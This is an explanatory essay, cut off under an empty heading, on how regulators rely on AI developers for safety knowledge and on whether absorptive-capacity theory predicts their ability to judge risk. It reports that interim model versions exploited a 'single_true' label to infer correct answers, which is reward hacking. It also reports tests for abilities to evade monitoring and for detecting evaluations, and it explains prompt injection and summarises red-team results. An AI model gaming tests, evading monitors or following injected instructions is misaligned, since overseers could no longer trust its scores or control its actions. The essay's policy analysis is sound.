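# Regulators' reliance on AI developers for safety knowledge, and their own ability to judge risk

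## How governments learn about AI risk

Governments get most of their knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI from the companies that build it. A handful of firms, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. These firms hold the models and the records of how they were made, employ most of the people who understand them, and run most of the safety tests. Since 2023, several states have set up public bodies to run their own tests, and a few legislatures have placed legal duties on developers, but governments still rely mainly on what the companies know. It is an open question whether this reliance weakens a public body's own ability to judge risk, helps to build it, or does either depending on conditions.

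The American company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government testing body, had three working days to test it, and its American counterpart had one week. The blogger miclchen took these figures from Anthropic's report on the model for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with an AI system and spot-checked. Apollo Research, a private testing group, also had early access but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Other testing periods on the list range from about a week to the four weeks that one private tester had with OpenAI's GPT-5. Under the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such testing. Many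 companies don't disclose how long testing lasted, so the list is a poor guide to what is typical.

By the time a company releases a model, its staff know what went into the training, how earlier versions behaved, which tests they ran but did not publish, and how the model performs in ordinary work. For example, Anthropic's engineers used Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November 2026 for software migrations they could not otherwise have managed, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An outside tester's knowledge is largely limited to what it observes in the time available and what the company tells it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models before release, recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the launch. It had remote access to the model and some information from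 Anthropic.

Public bodies do have some advantages over developers in judging risk. They can run the same test on rival firms' models before release, which no single developer can easily do, and they can draw on secret intelligence about who is trying to acquire weapons. UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer at the time, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it. But the institute lacks the time to test models in depth. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI had run four tests relevant to whether overseers can follow the model's written reasoning, and had found abilities that could let the model evade monitoring. It had not completed the tests in which the model uses tools to work through a task, so it made no claim about whether Astra does evade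 monitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes these results and the institute's caveat that limited testing time had limited the depth of its analysis.

### The vocabulary, and a little history

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model that qualified as a *frontier model* last year may not qualify now. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers topics from the model's skill at software engineering to its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

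*Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing a model before its public release, by the developer or an outsider. Much of this testing is automated, with software asking the model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers. In *red-teaming*, specialists act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards. Ilott and Leung also describe a more expensive method, the human uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial. Novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure how much the AI's help improves their results.

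*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, through better prompts, more tools, more attempts and more computing time. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, so OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. A model has *open weights* when its developer lets anyone download the trained parameters. A public body can test such a model whenever it can pay for the computing. To test a closed model, it needs the company's consent or a law that gives it access.

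Government institutions and rules for AI safety are recent. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Days earlier, it had set out nine safety practices for developers, including outside evaluation, but stressed that none were mandatory. It launched UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same time, and a year later Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents in an international network. Binding duties on developers came later, mainly through the EU's AI Act of 2024, which has a separate tier of obligations for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both laws.

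### Evaluation bodies, regulators and ministries

An *evaluation body* tests models but has no power to impose rules. Examples are UK AISI and the American body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since been called CAISI and CAISSI. Ilott and Leung say that UK AISI's tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. A *regulator* has legal power to demand information, set requirements or penalise, as the European Commission does under the AI Act. *Ministries*, here including the offices around a president or prime minister, take advice from both and hold powers of their own that may have nothing to do with AI. The US government used such a power in June 2026, when it issued an emergency export control order against two Anthropic models. Anthropic shut them off for all users worldwide,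 as the Norwegian research institute Simula recounts in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Most of the new capacity to evaluate AI is in bodies that have no power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues found this to be true of almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, counting the EU as one, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, so the findings describe states that must judge models built in other countries.

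CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes its officials as informally reporting to a White House office. If advisers answer to the people they advise, outsiders have trouble telling technical findings from political preferences.

### Documents, access and people

Regulators get knowledge from AI developers through documents, access to models, and people who move from developers to government. Documents take the least effort to obtain, and include system cards, risk reports, and confidential answers to officials' questions. But by the time regulators read them, the company has already chosen what to test, where to set the threshold for alarm, and what to disclose.

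Developers give testers different levels of access to their models. At the lowest level, a tester sends queries to the finished product over the internet. At higher levels, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or opens its internal records. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had a helpful-only version of Astra and ran its capability tests with OpenAI's protective filters turned off. Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, since wider access makes it easier for someone to steal a model or its design.

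Some knowledge is never written down, such as which results surprised the engineers or which test they privately distrust. It spreads when people are hired, go on secondment (a temporary posting with a return expected) or talk to each other. Evaluators can combine what people tell them with other evidence. For example, METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model mainly on its performance in one programming task, together with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher there.

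Even independent findings tend to reach the public through the company. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off, and the British results on Astra appear in OpenAI's own card. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the US government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, so outsiders could not check what companies had agreed to hand over. Some knowledge also passes from governments to developers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes developers using the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

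### Four tests of the ability to judge

Suppose, then, that a public body comes to learn more from developers by any of these routes. Does it become better or worse at judging risk for itself, and does the answer depend on how much research, testing and training it does on its own? (The second half of the question comes from the theory of absorptive capacity, on which an organisation needs knowledge of its own to use anyone else's.) "Judging for itself" is too loose a phrase to settle anything, so it helps to break it into things that a body either can or cannot do:

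1. ask its own questions, beyond those the developer chose to answer;
2. rerun a developer's test, or change it;
3. find an error in a developer's claim;
4. reach a different conclusion that it can defend.

Developers of the strongest models no longer say flatly that their models give no serious help with a biological weapon. The claim at issue is now that a model gives no serious help with a *new* weapon. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats. It denies only that Astra reaches the next level, at which a model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or carries out the whole engineering cycle unaided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly places the model above the threshold for known weapons and below the one for novel weapons. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Mythos 5, in June 2026 that the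 judgement about novel weapons was "much less clear" than before.

A regulator that can ask its own questions about biological risk will want to know whom a model helps and at what stage. Novices lack laboratory skills, while experts lack good designs, so testing a model with one group is weak evidence about the other. Asking good questions does not require special access. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed from the published card that Mythos 5.2 fell below the higher biological threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have put it above.

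Rerunning the test is harder because it requires the model, the data and biologists. Three of the four tests OpenAI now relies on for its denial about Astra use unpublished laboratory measurements, so outsiders cannot repeat them without cooperation. Simula's analysts found the same problem with the card for Mythos 5, where outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. An outside body that cannot repeat a developer's test can still use its own, as SecureBio did.

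Officials without testing experience may miss errors in a developer's results. OpenAI scored Astra on sixty questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, and the model got 63 percent, well below the expert threshold of 80 percent. But it had declined to answer sixteen of the questions fully. Counting those as correct raises the score to 90 percent, and excluding them, as SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, gives about 86 percent. OpenAI reports both 63 and 90 percent and relies on the higher figure. A less careful developer might report only the lower one, and an official who had never run such a test would have no particular reason to be suspicious. Other errors are visible only in the raw records. By reading transcripts, OpenAI's staff discovered that some interim versions of the model had used a software label containing "single_true" to work out how many answers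 were right in a protein test.

A government body needs its own evidence to reach a different conclusion from a developer's. The UK AI Security Institute has some. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This does not refute a claim about novel weapons, since following a protocol is different from inventing a pathogen, but it gives the institute a basis for argument. OpenAI's thresholds are also open to dispute. The company calls those for its three newest tests preliminary, and set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and a body with its own biologists might argue for a lower threshold. The public might not hear that argument, however. Ilott and Leung note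 that the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. If it disagrees with a developer only in private, outsiders may assume that it agrees.

### Lost skill, missing skill and skill without power

The phrase "governments depend on the companies" covers every reason a government body can fail these tests, though those reasons are largely unrelated.

A regulator that relies on an AI developer's safety tests may have lost the ability to run its own as a result. In that case, its staff once ran such tests but stopped practising because the developer's results came to seem good enough. Showing this requires a record over time of independent tests that the regulator used to perform and can no longer repeat. The record must also show that the decline followed the growth in reliance rather than another cause, such as a budget cut or staff leaving for better-paid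 jobs.

Regulators may never have had the skill to judge AI risk. The sign of this would be the absence of any past test suite, specialist posts, or report that contradicted a developer. It is the natural first guess when an established regulator performs badly on AI, because four in five of the bodies involved in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI. Even the dedicated institutes go back only to the end of 2023. Three years is a short baseline, so governments' weakness today is not enough to show that reliance on AI companies has already eroded their skill.

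The remaining possibility is that a body has the skill to judge risk but lacks the power to use it. Its performance will then vary with its access, while its staff and methods stay much the same. Events in the autumn of 2026 come close to an experiment on this. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to UK AISI, though American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released further models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both firms to keep them from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,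 said on 12 October that the institute would keep its access before release. The card for Mythos 5.2 in November again had a section on UK AISI's testing. The institute's scientists are unlikely to have lost their skill in September and regained it by November, and they had tested Astra in time for its release on 3 September, so it is more likely that their permission to test changed.

A legal right of access would deal with that problem, but it would not help a body with no staff to run the tests. By the institute's first anniversary in November 2024, the British government had announced plans to establish it in law, a move Ilott and Leung called critical to its power and independence. Nearly two years later, the institute still needed a company's consent to get access to a new model.

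## Why using outside knowledge requires knowledge of one's own

In *Innovation and Learning* (*Economic Journal*, 1989), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm can use other people's research only to the extent that it does research itself, because doing research also teaches its staff to understand findings made elsewhere. They called this ability *absorptive capacity*. Economists had treated research spending as producing only new knowledge, and usually assumed that competitors get whatever leaks out for free, which gives every firm a reason to spend less and wait for the others. Cohen and Levinthal's theory is about profit-seeking firms, not regulators. But it states how an organisation's own effort and other people's knowledge combine, so it can be used to express a vague worry about dependence on AI companies in a form that allows calculation.

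### The model of 1989

The central equation of the paper gives the amount $z_i$ that firm $i$ adds to its technical and scientific knowledge:

$$z_i = M_i + \gamma_i\Big(\theta \sum_{j \neq i} M_j + T\Big)$$

$M_i$ is the firm's own investment in research. The bracket contains all the outside knowledge the firm could in principle learn from. In it, $\sum M_j$ is the research of the other firms in the industry, $\theta$ (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that research that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from beyond the industry, for instance from university and government laboratories. The firm's absorptive capacity, $\gamma_i$ (also between 0 and 1), is the fraction of this outside knowledge that it actually gets.

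If $\gamma_i$ were fixed at 1, the equation would describe the older view that anyone can use leaked knowledge without effort. Cohen and Levinthal instead set $\gamma_i = \gamma(M_i, \beta)$, where $M_i$ is the firm's own research and $\beta$ is how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. The fraction $\gamma_i$ rises with $M_i$, though each further unit of research adds less than the one before, and it falls as $\beta$ rises.

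Now write $K$ for the whole bracket and ask what one more unit of own research brings:

$$\frac{dz}{dM} = 1 + \gamma_M K$$

The 1 is the new finding itself. $\gamma_M$ is the amount by which one more unit of research raises the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm can use, so $\gamma_M K$ is what the firm gains by understanding others' work better. This second term grows with $K$, so more outside knowledge raises the return on the firm's own research, as long as that research improves its understanding at all. If anyone could follow the outside knowledge without training, $\gamma_M$ would be zero and research would bring only its own findings.

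Firms still have a reason to hold back on research, since their discoveries leak to rivals who use them to compete. According to Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, leakage is most likely to encourage research in industries where learning is difficult and a rival's advance does the firm little damage. A regulator has no rivals in this sense, so it lacks this reason to hold back. But it also lacks the profit motive that makes a firm in the model spend more on research when the return rises.

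### The same sum for a regulator

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the equation would mean for a public body. Let $M$ be the body's own effort, meaning the research, testing and training that it does itself, and let $K$ be the knowledge that AI developers supply. Let $b$ measure how hard that knowledge is to absorb. A simple formula for the usable share, called $g$ here, gives

$$z = M + gK, \qquad g = \frac{M}{M+b}$$

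In this formula $b$ is also the amount of own effort at which the body can use exactly half of what it receives.

| Situation | $M$ | $K$ | $b$ | $g$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 70 |
| Own effort cut | 5 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 25 |
| Own effort cut, disclosure doubled | 5 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 45 |
| Own effort kept, disclosure doubled | 20 | 200 | 20 | 0.5 | 120 |
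| Developers' knowledge harder to absorb | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0.2 | 40 |

Cutting the body's own effort by 15 units, from 20 to 5, reduces its knowledge by 45 units, because it also now understands only a fifth of what it receives instead of half. Doubling disclosure would not make up the loss. Developers would have to supply 325 units, more than three times the original amount, to bring the body's knowledge back to 70. If the body had kept its effort at 20, doubling disclosure would have raised its knowledge to 120.

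The body in the last row has made no cuts. It has the same staff and documents, but it ends up with 40 because models have become more complicated or the methods for testing them have changed. To recover, it would have to nearly double its own effort, to about 38.

Disclosure by itself does no harm in this model, because each further unit of $K$ adds $g$ to the total, and $g$ is never negative. The harm comes from cutting own effort or never making any. If $M$ is zero, the body uses nothing, however much the companies publish. Some European regulators may be close to this. The national authorities that supervise AI in the European Union have limited or no technical expertise in assessing it, depending on the country, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). In practice, a total of exactly zero is too low, since a lawyer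 can learn something from a plain summary, but it is closer to the truth for the raw results of a protein test.

Disclosure can still do harm indirectly, through the budget. In the model, a public body's own effort becomes more valuable as disclosure grows. One more unit of effort adds 2.25 units of knowledge at the starting point and 3.5 once disclosure has doubled. But a finance ministry may not pay for the extra effort, because it may have a fixed idea of how much expertise is enough. If it is content with 70 units of knowledge and disclosure doubles from 100 to 200, the body needs just under 9 units of effort instead of 20, and the ministry can cut it by more than half without visible loss. The loss appears only if the companies go back to supplying 100. Total knowledge then drops to about 39, whereas a body that had kept its effort at 20 would still have 70. Developers can reduce disclosure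 whenever access is voluntary, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Showing that disclosure makes public research more productive therefore does not answer the fear that it will make public research look unnecessary.

The total also doesn't show where the knowledge comes from. A body with own effort of 20 and disclosure of 100 has 70 units, 50 of them from developers. A body with own effort of 5 and disclosure of 325 also has 70 units, but 65 come from developers. Although their totals are equal, the two bodies are unlikely to be equally good at rerunning a company's test or finding an error in it, so $z$ is at best a rough measure of the ability to judge risk.

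### Where the formula is too simple

Dermot Leahy and Peter Neary generalised the 1989 model in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (2007). They accept its main result, that the need to learn makes one's own research more valuable and other people's research less beneficial. But they dispute two of its assumptions, including the assumption that harder outside knowledge always raises the value of one's own research. If the knowledge is impossible to absorb, research cannot help, so they expect the learning benefit to rise with difficulty at first and then fall.

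The formula for the regulator happens to behave as they say it should. With own effort at 20 and disclosure at 100, one more unit of effort is worth 2.25 when $b$ is 20 but only 1.8 when $b$ is 80, and this value falls towards 1 as $b$ grows. The theory therefore supports hiring more government staff when models are moderately hard to understand, but when models are extremely hard to understand, a few more staff would add little beyond their own findings.

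Leahy and Neary also call it unsatisfactory that the usable share does not depend on how much outside knowledge there is. For a regulator, this means that a team that can digest half of one system card can also digest half of fifty. Teams have limited time, so the share should fall as the amount of material grows. They discuss a different formula, by Kamien and Zang, in which it does fall. Under that formula, with equal weights on own and outside knowledge, doubling outside knowledge raises the usable amount by about 41 percent instead of 100, which would make the 120 in the table too optimistic.

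A third difficulty concerns bodies that start with almost no capacity of their own. In the illustration, the first unit of own effort adds the most. With $b$ at 20, it lets the body use nearly 5 of the developers' 100 units. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, argue that at sufficiently low levels of capacity, further outside knowledge may not strengthen the incentive to build one's own. Their argument is about countries far behind the technological frontier, but squaring $M$ and $b$ in the formula for the share gives a similar result here. A body with own effort of 20 still uses half of what it receives, but the first unit of effort now adds only a quarter of one unit. If this second curve is right, a ministry that appoints two AI specialists and waits for results will conclude that specialists are useless. Nobody has measured which curve fits regulators.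 A small team is a sensible start under the first curve but achieves little under the second until it grows.

The largest gap is the 1989 model's assumption that outside knowledge was not written to persuade the recipient. That is reasonable for what leaks from a rival's laboratory, but an AI company may well be trying to persuade its regulator. Cohen and Levinthal touch on the problem in a footnote on markets for information, where the better-informed seller may exploit a buyer who cannot tell what the information is worth. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats it as a reason to regulate technology less, because large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. In the formula, if some of $K$ is misleading, another unit can reduce what the body knows unless the body can spot the misleading part.

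### Prior knowledge, gatekeepers and lockout

In the equation, an organisation's own effort raises the share of outside knowledge it can use. The 1990 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly* explains why. It divides absorptive capacity into the abilities to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and attributes all three mostly to what the organisation already knows about related matters.

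People store new facts by linking them to old ones, so those who know more learn faster. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who met LISP as their first language. Brief exposure does little to help later learning. Work by the psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that people who stop practising one type of problem before they have reliably learned it carry little over to the next. An official who has spent a month trying to make a test work will notice different things in a developer's briefing than one who has only sat through briefings.

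An organisation's capacity to use outside knowledge depends on how well its members share that knowledge, as well as on their individual capacities. Many organisations rely on *gatekeepers*, people who follow outside developments and translate them for everyone else. An evaluation body does this for a whole government. Cohen and Levinthal point out that even an able gatekeeper cannot make up for colleagues who lack the background to understand the translation. They also think that many points of contact work better than a single gatekeeper when technology changes fast and nobody knows in advance where in the organisation a piece of news will matter. On this reasoning, a state with one excellent AI institute but no technical staff at its health, finance and energy regulators has less capacity than the institute's reputation would suggest.

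The article is sceptical about buying capacity by hiring people, contracting for consultants or acquiring a company. Much of what makes expertise useful is knowledge of the particular organisation, such as its needs, its routines and who knows what, and people learn that only by working there. Research on new technical staff found considerable delays before they became integrated. For a regulator, such knowledge includes what evidence will survive an appeal and which of a company's duties a test result bears on. The scepticism applies only where the bought expertise must fit with the organisation's other work, so a regulator that needs one well-defined laboratory measurement can pay for it. For anything less well defined, public bodies face a difficult choice that *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes. Hiring means competing with private-sector salaries, while collaborating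 with outsiders raises questions about independence and capture.

Because knowledge builds on knowledge, the timing of investment also matters. Cohen and Levinthal use the term *lockout* for the extreme case, in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and may never again be able to use new information from it. A firm that has fallen behind does not grasp the significance of early signals, so it keeps its old beliefs about how promising the field is and sees no reason to invest. Even if it does notice, catching up now requires more investment because the firm lacks the earlier knowledge that the new knowledge builds on. The firm may behave rationally at every step. When calculators went from electromechanical parts to electronics, a number of established makers left the industry. The static formula omits these effects of timing, so a body that restores its effort from 5 to 20 is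 back at 70 the next day.

An organisation with little expertise sees few opportunities, so it sets low goals, does little research, and stays inexpert. It reacts to failures, whereas an expert organisation looks for opportunities. An inexpert regulator would discover a gap in its testing after an accident.

The UK AI Security Institute's quick start is evidence against a strong version of lockout for AI. However, AI testing was itself new in 2023, so a newcomer had little to catch up on. The theory predicts that entry gets harder as findings build on earlier findings and as the field moves faster. If so, a government that begins in 2027 should expect to take longer to catch up than Britain did.

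### Learning from one partner, and acting on what one learns

*Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (Lane and Lubatkin, 1998) argues that an organisation's absorptive capacity depends on which organisation it is learning from, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as the same for every source. Lane and Lubatkin studied research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Partners learned more from each other when they had similar basic scientific knowledge, belonged to similar research communities, and had similar ways of paying and managing people. These similarities explained learning better than research spending did, which is a difficulty for the 1989 model because it explains absorptive capacity by research spending alone.

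The finding suggests that a regulator would learn most from AI companies by becoming like them: hiring from the same laboratories, working in the same style and, as far as the treasury allows, paying in the same way. Unlike a company in an alliance, however, a regulator has good reason to worry if it starts to think like the companies it learns from, because a shared outlook is one way regulatory capture comes about. The regulator needs similar knowledge of machine learning, but it would do better without a similar view of which risks are worth taking. Data on alliances cannot show whether it can gain that knowledge without also drifting towards the companies' view of risk.

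Understanding outside knowledge is also different from acting on it. In a review of absorptive capacity for the *Academy of Management Review*, Zahra and George (2002) distinguished *potential* capacity, which consists of acquiring and assimilating outside knowledge, from *realised* capacity, which consists of transforming that knowledge, by combining it with what the organisation already has, and exploiting it. An organisation can have strong potential capacity and weak realised capacity. Most bodies that evaluate AI are in this position almost by design, since they have no power over developers. A larger budget would raise their potential capacity but not their realised capacity, unless a regulator or minister acts on what they find.

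Todorova and Durisin (2007) criticised the four-step sequence. They argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, needed when new knowledge does not fit existing ideas, and they restored the original first step, recognising that knowledge is valuable. Their version suits AI testing better. A body can add a report that a model scored higher on a familiar test to what it already knows. But a report that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test casts doubt on earlier scores too, so the body has to reconsider those scores to absorb the finding.

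### Evidence for the theory, and its fit to public bodies

Cohen and Levinthal tested their model on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey in which research managers rated how relevant eleven fields of science and several outside sources of knowledge were to progress in their line of business. They reasoned that basic science is not aimed at any firm's needs, so a firm must work harder to use it than to use applied science. If firms do research partly in order to learn, they should spend more where the relevant outside knowledge is basic, and the results matched this prediction. In one estimate, greater relevance of the basic sciences was associated with higher research spending relative to sales (a coefficient of 0.189), while the coefficient for the applied sciences was slightly negative (−0.080). The difference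 was statistically significant under all three methods of estimation. Computer science was an exception because it is an applied field but showed the pattern of a basic one, which Cohen and Levinthal attributed to its rapid pace.

The sources of knowledge followed a similar pattern. Knowledge from universities was associated with the most research, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers, and equipment suppliers, although not every step in the ranking was statistically significant. A developer briefing a regulator resembles an equipment supplier, which tailors what it says to the customer. The briefing is easy to absorb because the developer has already decided what the regulator needs to hear.

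This is good evidence that firms spend as though learning mattered, but weaker evidence that they learned, because the study did not observe their use of outside knowledge. Nor could it directly observe how difficult learning was. Knott (2008) offered a different explanation for the link between research and returns, in which some firms are better at research and therefore do more of it. This applies to regulators too. If a well-funded institute performs well, it may have got the money because it had good people to begin with, and a government that copied the budget might not get the same result. Knott also doubted that heavier spending makes a firm better at using rivals' findings, since a firm that spends more gets closer to the frontier and has less left to learn from them. That doubt hardly applies to regulators, since none is near the frontier of AI.

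In *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, Cassiman and Veugelers (2006) used data on Belgian manufacturers to test whether in-house research raises the payoff from acquiring outside knowledge, and vice versa. Their results suggest that it does, but that the strength of the effect varies with a firm's circumstances, particularly how much it relies on universities and research centres. *Research versus development* (2023) cites the study in its account of how firms gain from external knowledge. For AI regulators, the 2006 study lends support to the multiplication in the formula, where $M$ makes $K$ more useful. It doesn't show how large the effect would be, because a firm's payoff is new products and sales, while a regulator has no comparable measure and may never learn that it prevented an accident.

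The main obstacle to applying the theory to government is that public bodies have no measure like profit. A firm that misunderstands outside research eventually loses money. A public body that misunderstands a safety report may see no consequence for years, and its budget depends more on politics than on performance. Harvey and others (2010) argued in *Public Management Review* that absorptive capacity could still help to explain why some public organisations perform better than others. Their framework for studying the question makes it plausible that the theory applies to public bodies, but it does not show how large any effect would be.

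The concept of absorptive capacity calls for caution even in research on companies, where it originated. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) reviewed 289 papers on it from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had *reified* it, treating it as a thing whose meaning everyone knows and no longer examining the assumptions behind it. Studies often used research spending as a proxy for the capacity. A later meta-analysis by Zou, Ertug and George (2018) found that the link between absorptive capacity and innovation is stronger when researchers measure the capacity by survey than when they use archival data, perhaps because managers who believe that their company innovates are also inclined to report that it learns well. An AI institute's headcount or budget would be an equally loose measure. Better evidence would be that the institute has rerun a developer's test or caught a mistake.

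### Talking with experts and doing the work

Must a regulator's staff be able to build AI models, or is it enough to understand the people who do? *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work competently with specialists without being able to do it oneself. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with specialists, as Collins did with physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell who had written which.

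Regulators could learn to discuss AI credibly for a fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that AI governance relies on this kind of interactional expertise today, but that it "starts to run out" for frontier AI. Disclosure helps an overseer who could understand the facts if given them. But frontier models can detect that they are being tested, with an accuracy approaching 80 percent in research that Rost cites, and adjust what they do. An evaluator with a model's full parameters and training records might therefore still be unable to say how it will behave in use.

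Rost adds an argument from the philosophy of testimony. Laypeople can reasonably depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, because experts work among peers who criticise them. An outsider can check how an expert fares against rivals, whether other experts agree, how often the expert has been right, and whether the expert has a conflict of interest. Rost holds that these signs are missing at the frontier of AI, since a model has no community of equals and builds its record largely in tests that it can learn to game.

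The evidence for this is thin, as Rost acknowledges. It consists of one person's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to companies' voluntary commitments. The arrangements that deal with the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the ratings cannot separate the effects of the two. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has long experience and the power to order recalls, was rated well even though it oversees fairly sophisticated devices.

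The argument also conflates two gaps, one between a regulator and a company and the other between any human being and a very capable model. Collins and Evans's distinction concerns the first. A regulator that learned to do the work as well as the company does would close that gap, but both would still face a model that neither fully understands. The signs of trustworthiness are also more useful than Rost allows. A regulator mostly has to judge companies' claims about models, and it can consult rivals and outside testers and check the companies' past predictions. The companies do have conflicts of interest, but an outsider can see those without any expertise.

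Training a frontier model and testing one are different kinds of work, and a public body can become fully practised at testing without any experience of training. Someone who has scored biology tests knows to check whether refusals lowered a score, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. Someone who only talks to developers might never hear about this problem. Practice in testing helps a great deal with rerunning tests and finding errors. It helps less with disputes about training, such as whether a company's safety training removed a dangerous ability or taught the model to hide it. To settle that, evaluators would want to train models themselves and observe the results. They can do this with small models at modest cost, but a frontier model may not behave the same way.

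## What developers' tests and system cards can and cannot tell a regulator

A regulator that does little testing of its own can check some steps of the tests described in a system card more fully than others. One claim in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### One claim, from the tasks to the published sentence

OpenAI calls Astra its "most robust model to prompt injection to date". In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file to try to get an AI agent to obey them instead of its user. An agent that follows the hidden instructions might leak private data, delete files or send someone money.

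The outside evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own collections of early 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Step | What OpenAI reports | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer | The attacks, to see how hard they are and which ones Gray Swan left out |
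| Elicitation | Results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts | The model, to try more attempts or newer attacks |
| Scoring | Estimated chance of at least one success, averaged over types of harm | The raw records, to see what counted as a success |
| Threshold | A comparison with Sol, with no pass mark | The card |
| Safeguards | Switched on for Astra | The model, with safeguards on and off |
| Final judgement | "Most robust … to date" | The card, to see whether the sentence follows from the figures |

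The figures support the sentence, at least as a comparison with Sol. But a regulator wants to know whether Astra is robust enough, and a comparison with an older model can't show that. Attackers still succeeded in roughly one scenario in twelve. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can access, and OpenAI doesn't say what rate would have led it to hold the model back.

The attacks also predate Astra, since Gray Swan's collections end in April 2026 and Astra came out in September. An attacker who studies Astra itself may do better. OpenAI says that Astra had its safeguards on but does not say in the same sentence whether Sol did, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions.

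Astra did better in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, failed against Astra 99.79 percent of the time, up from 96.23 percent. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist such attacks, so the high score may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker. OpenAI reduced this problem in a separate test of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

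On 22 September, nineteen days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A reader of the first version had little chance of noticing the error, but anyone with access to the model could have found it by running HealthBench, which is public.

### Ten attempts instead of one

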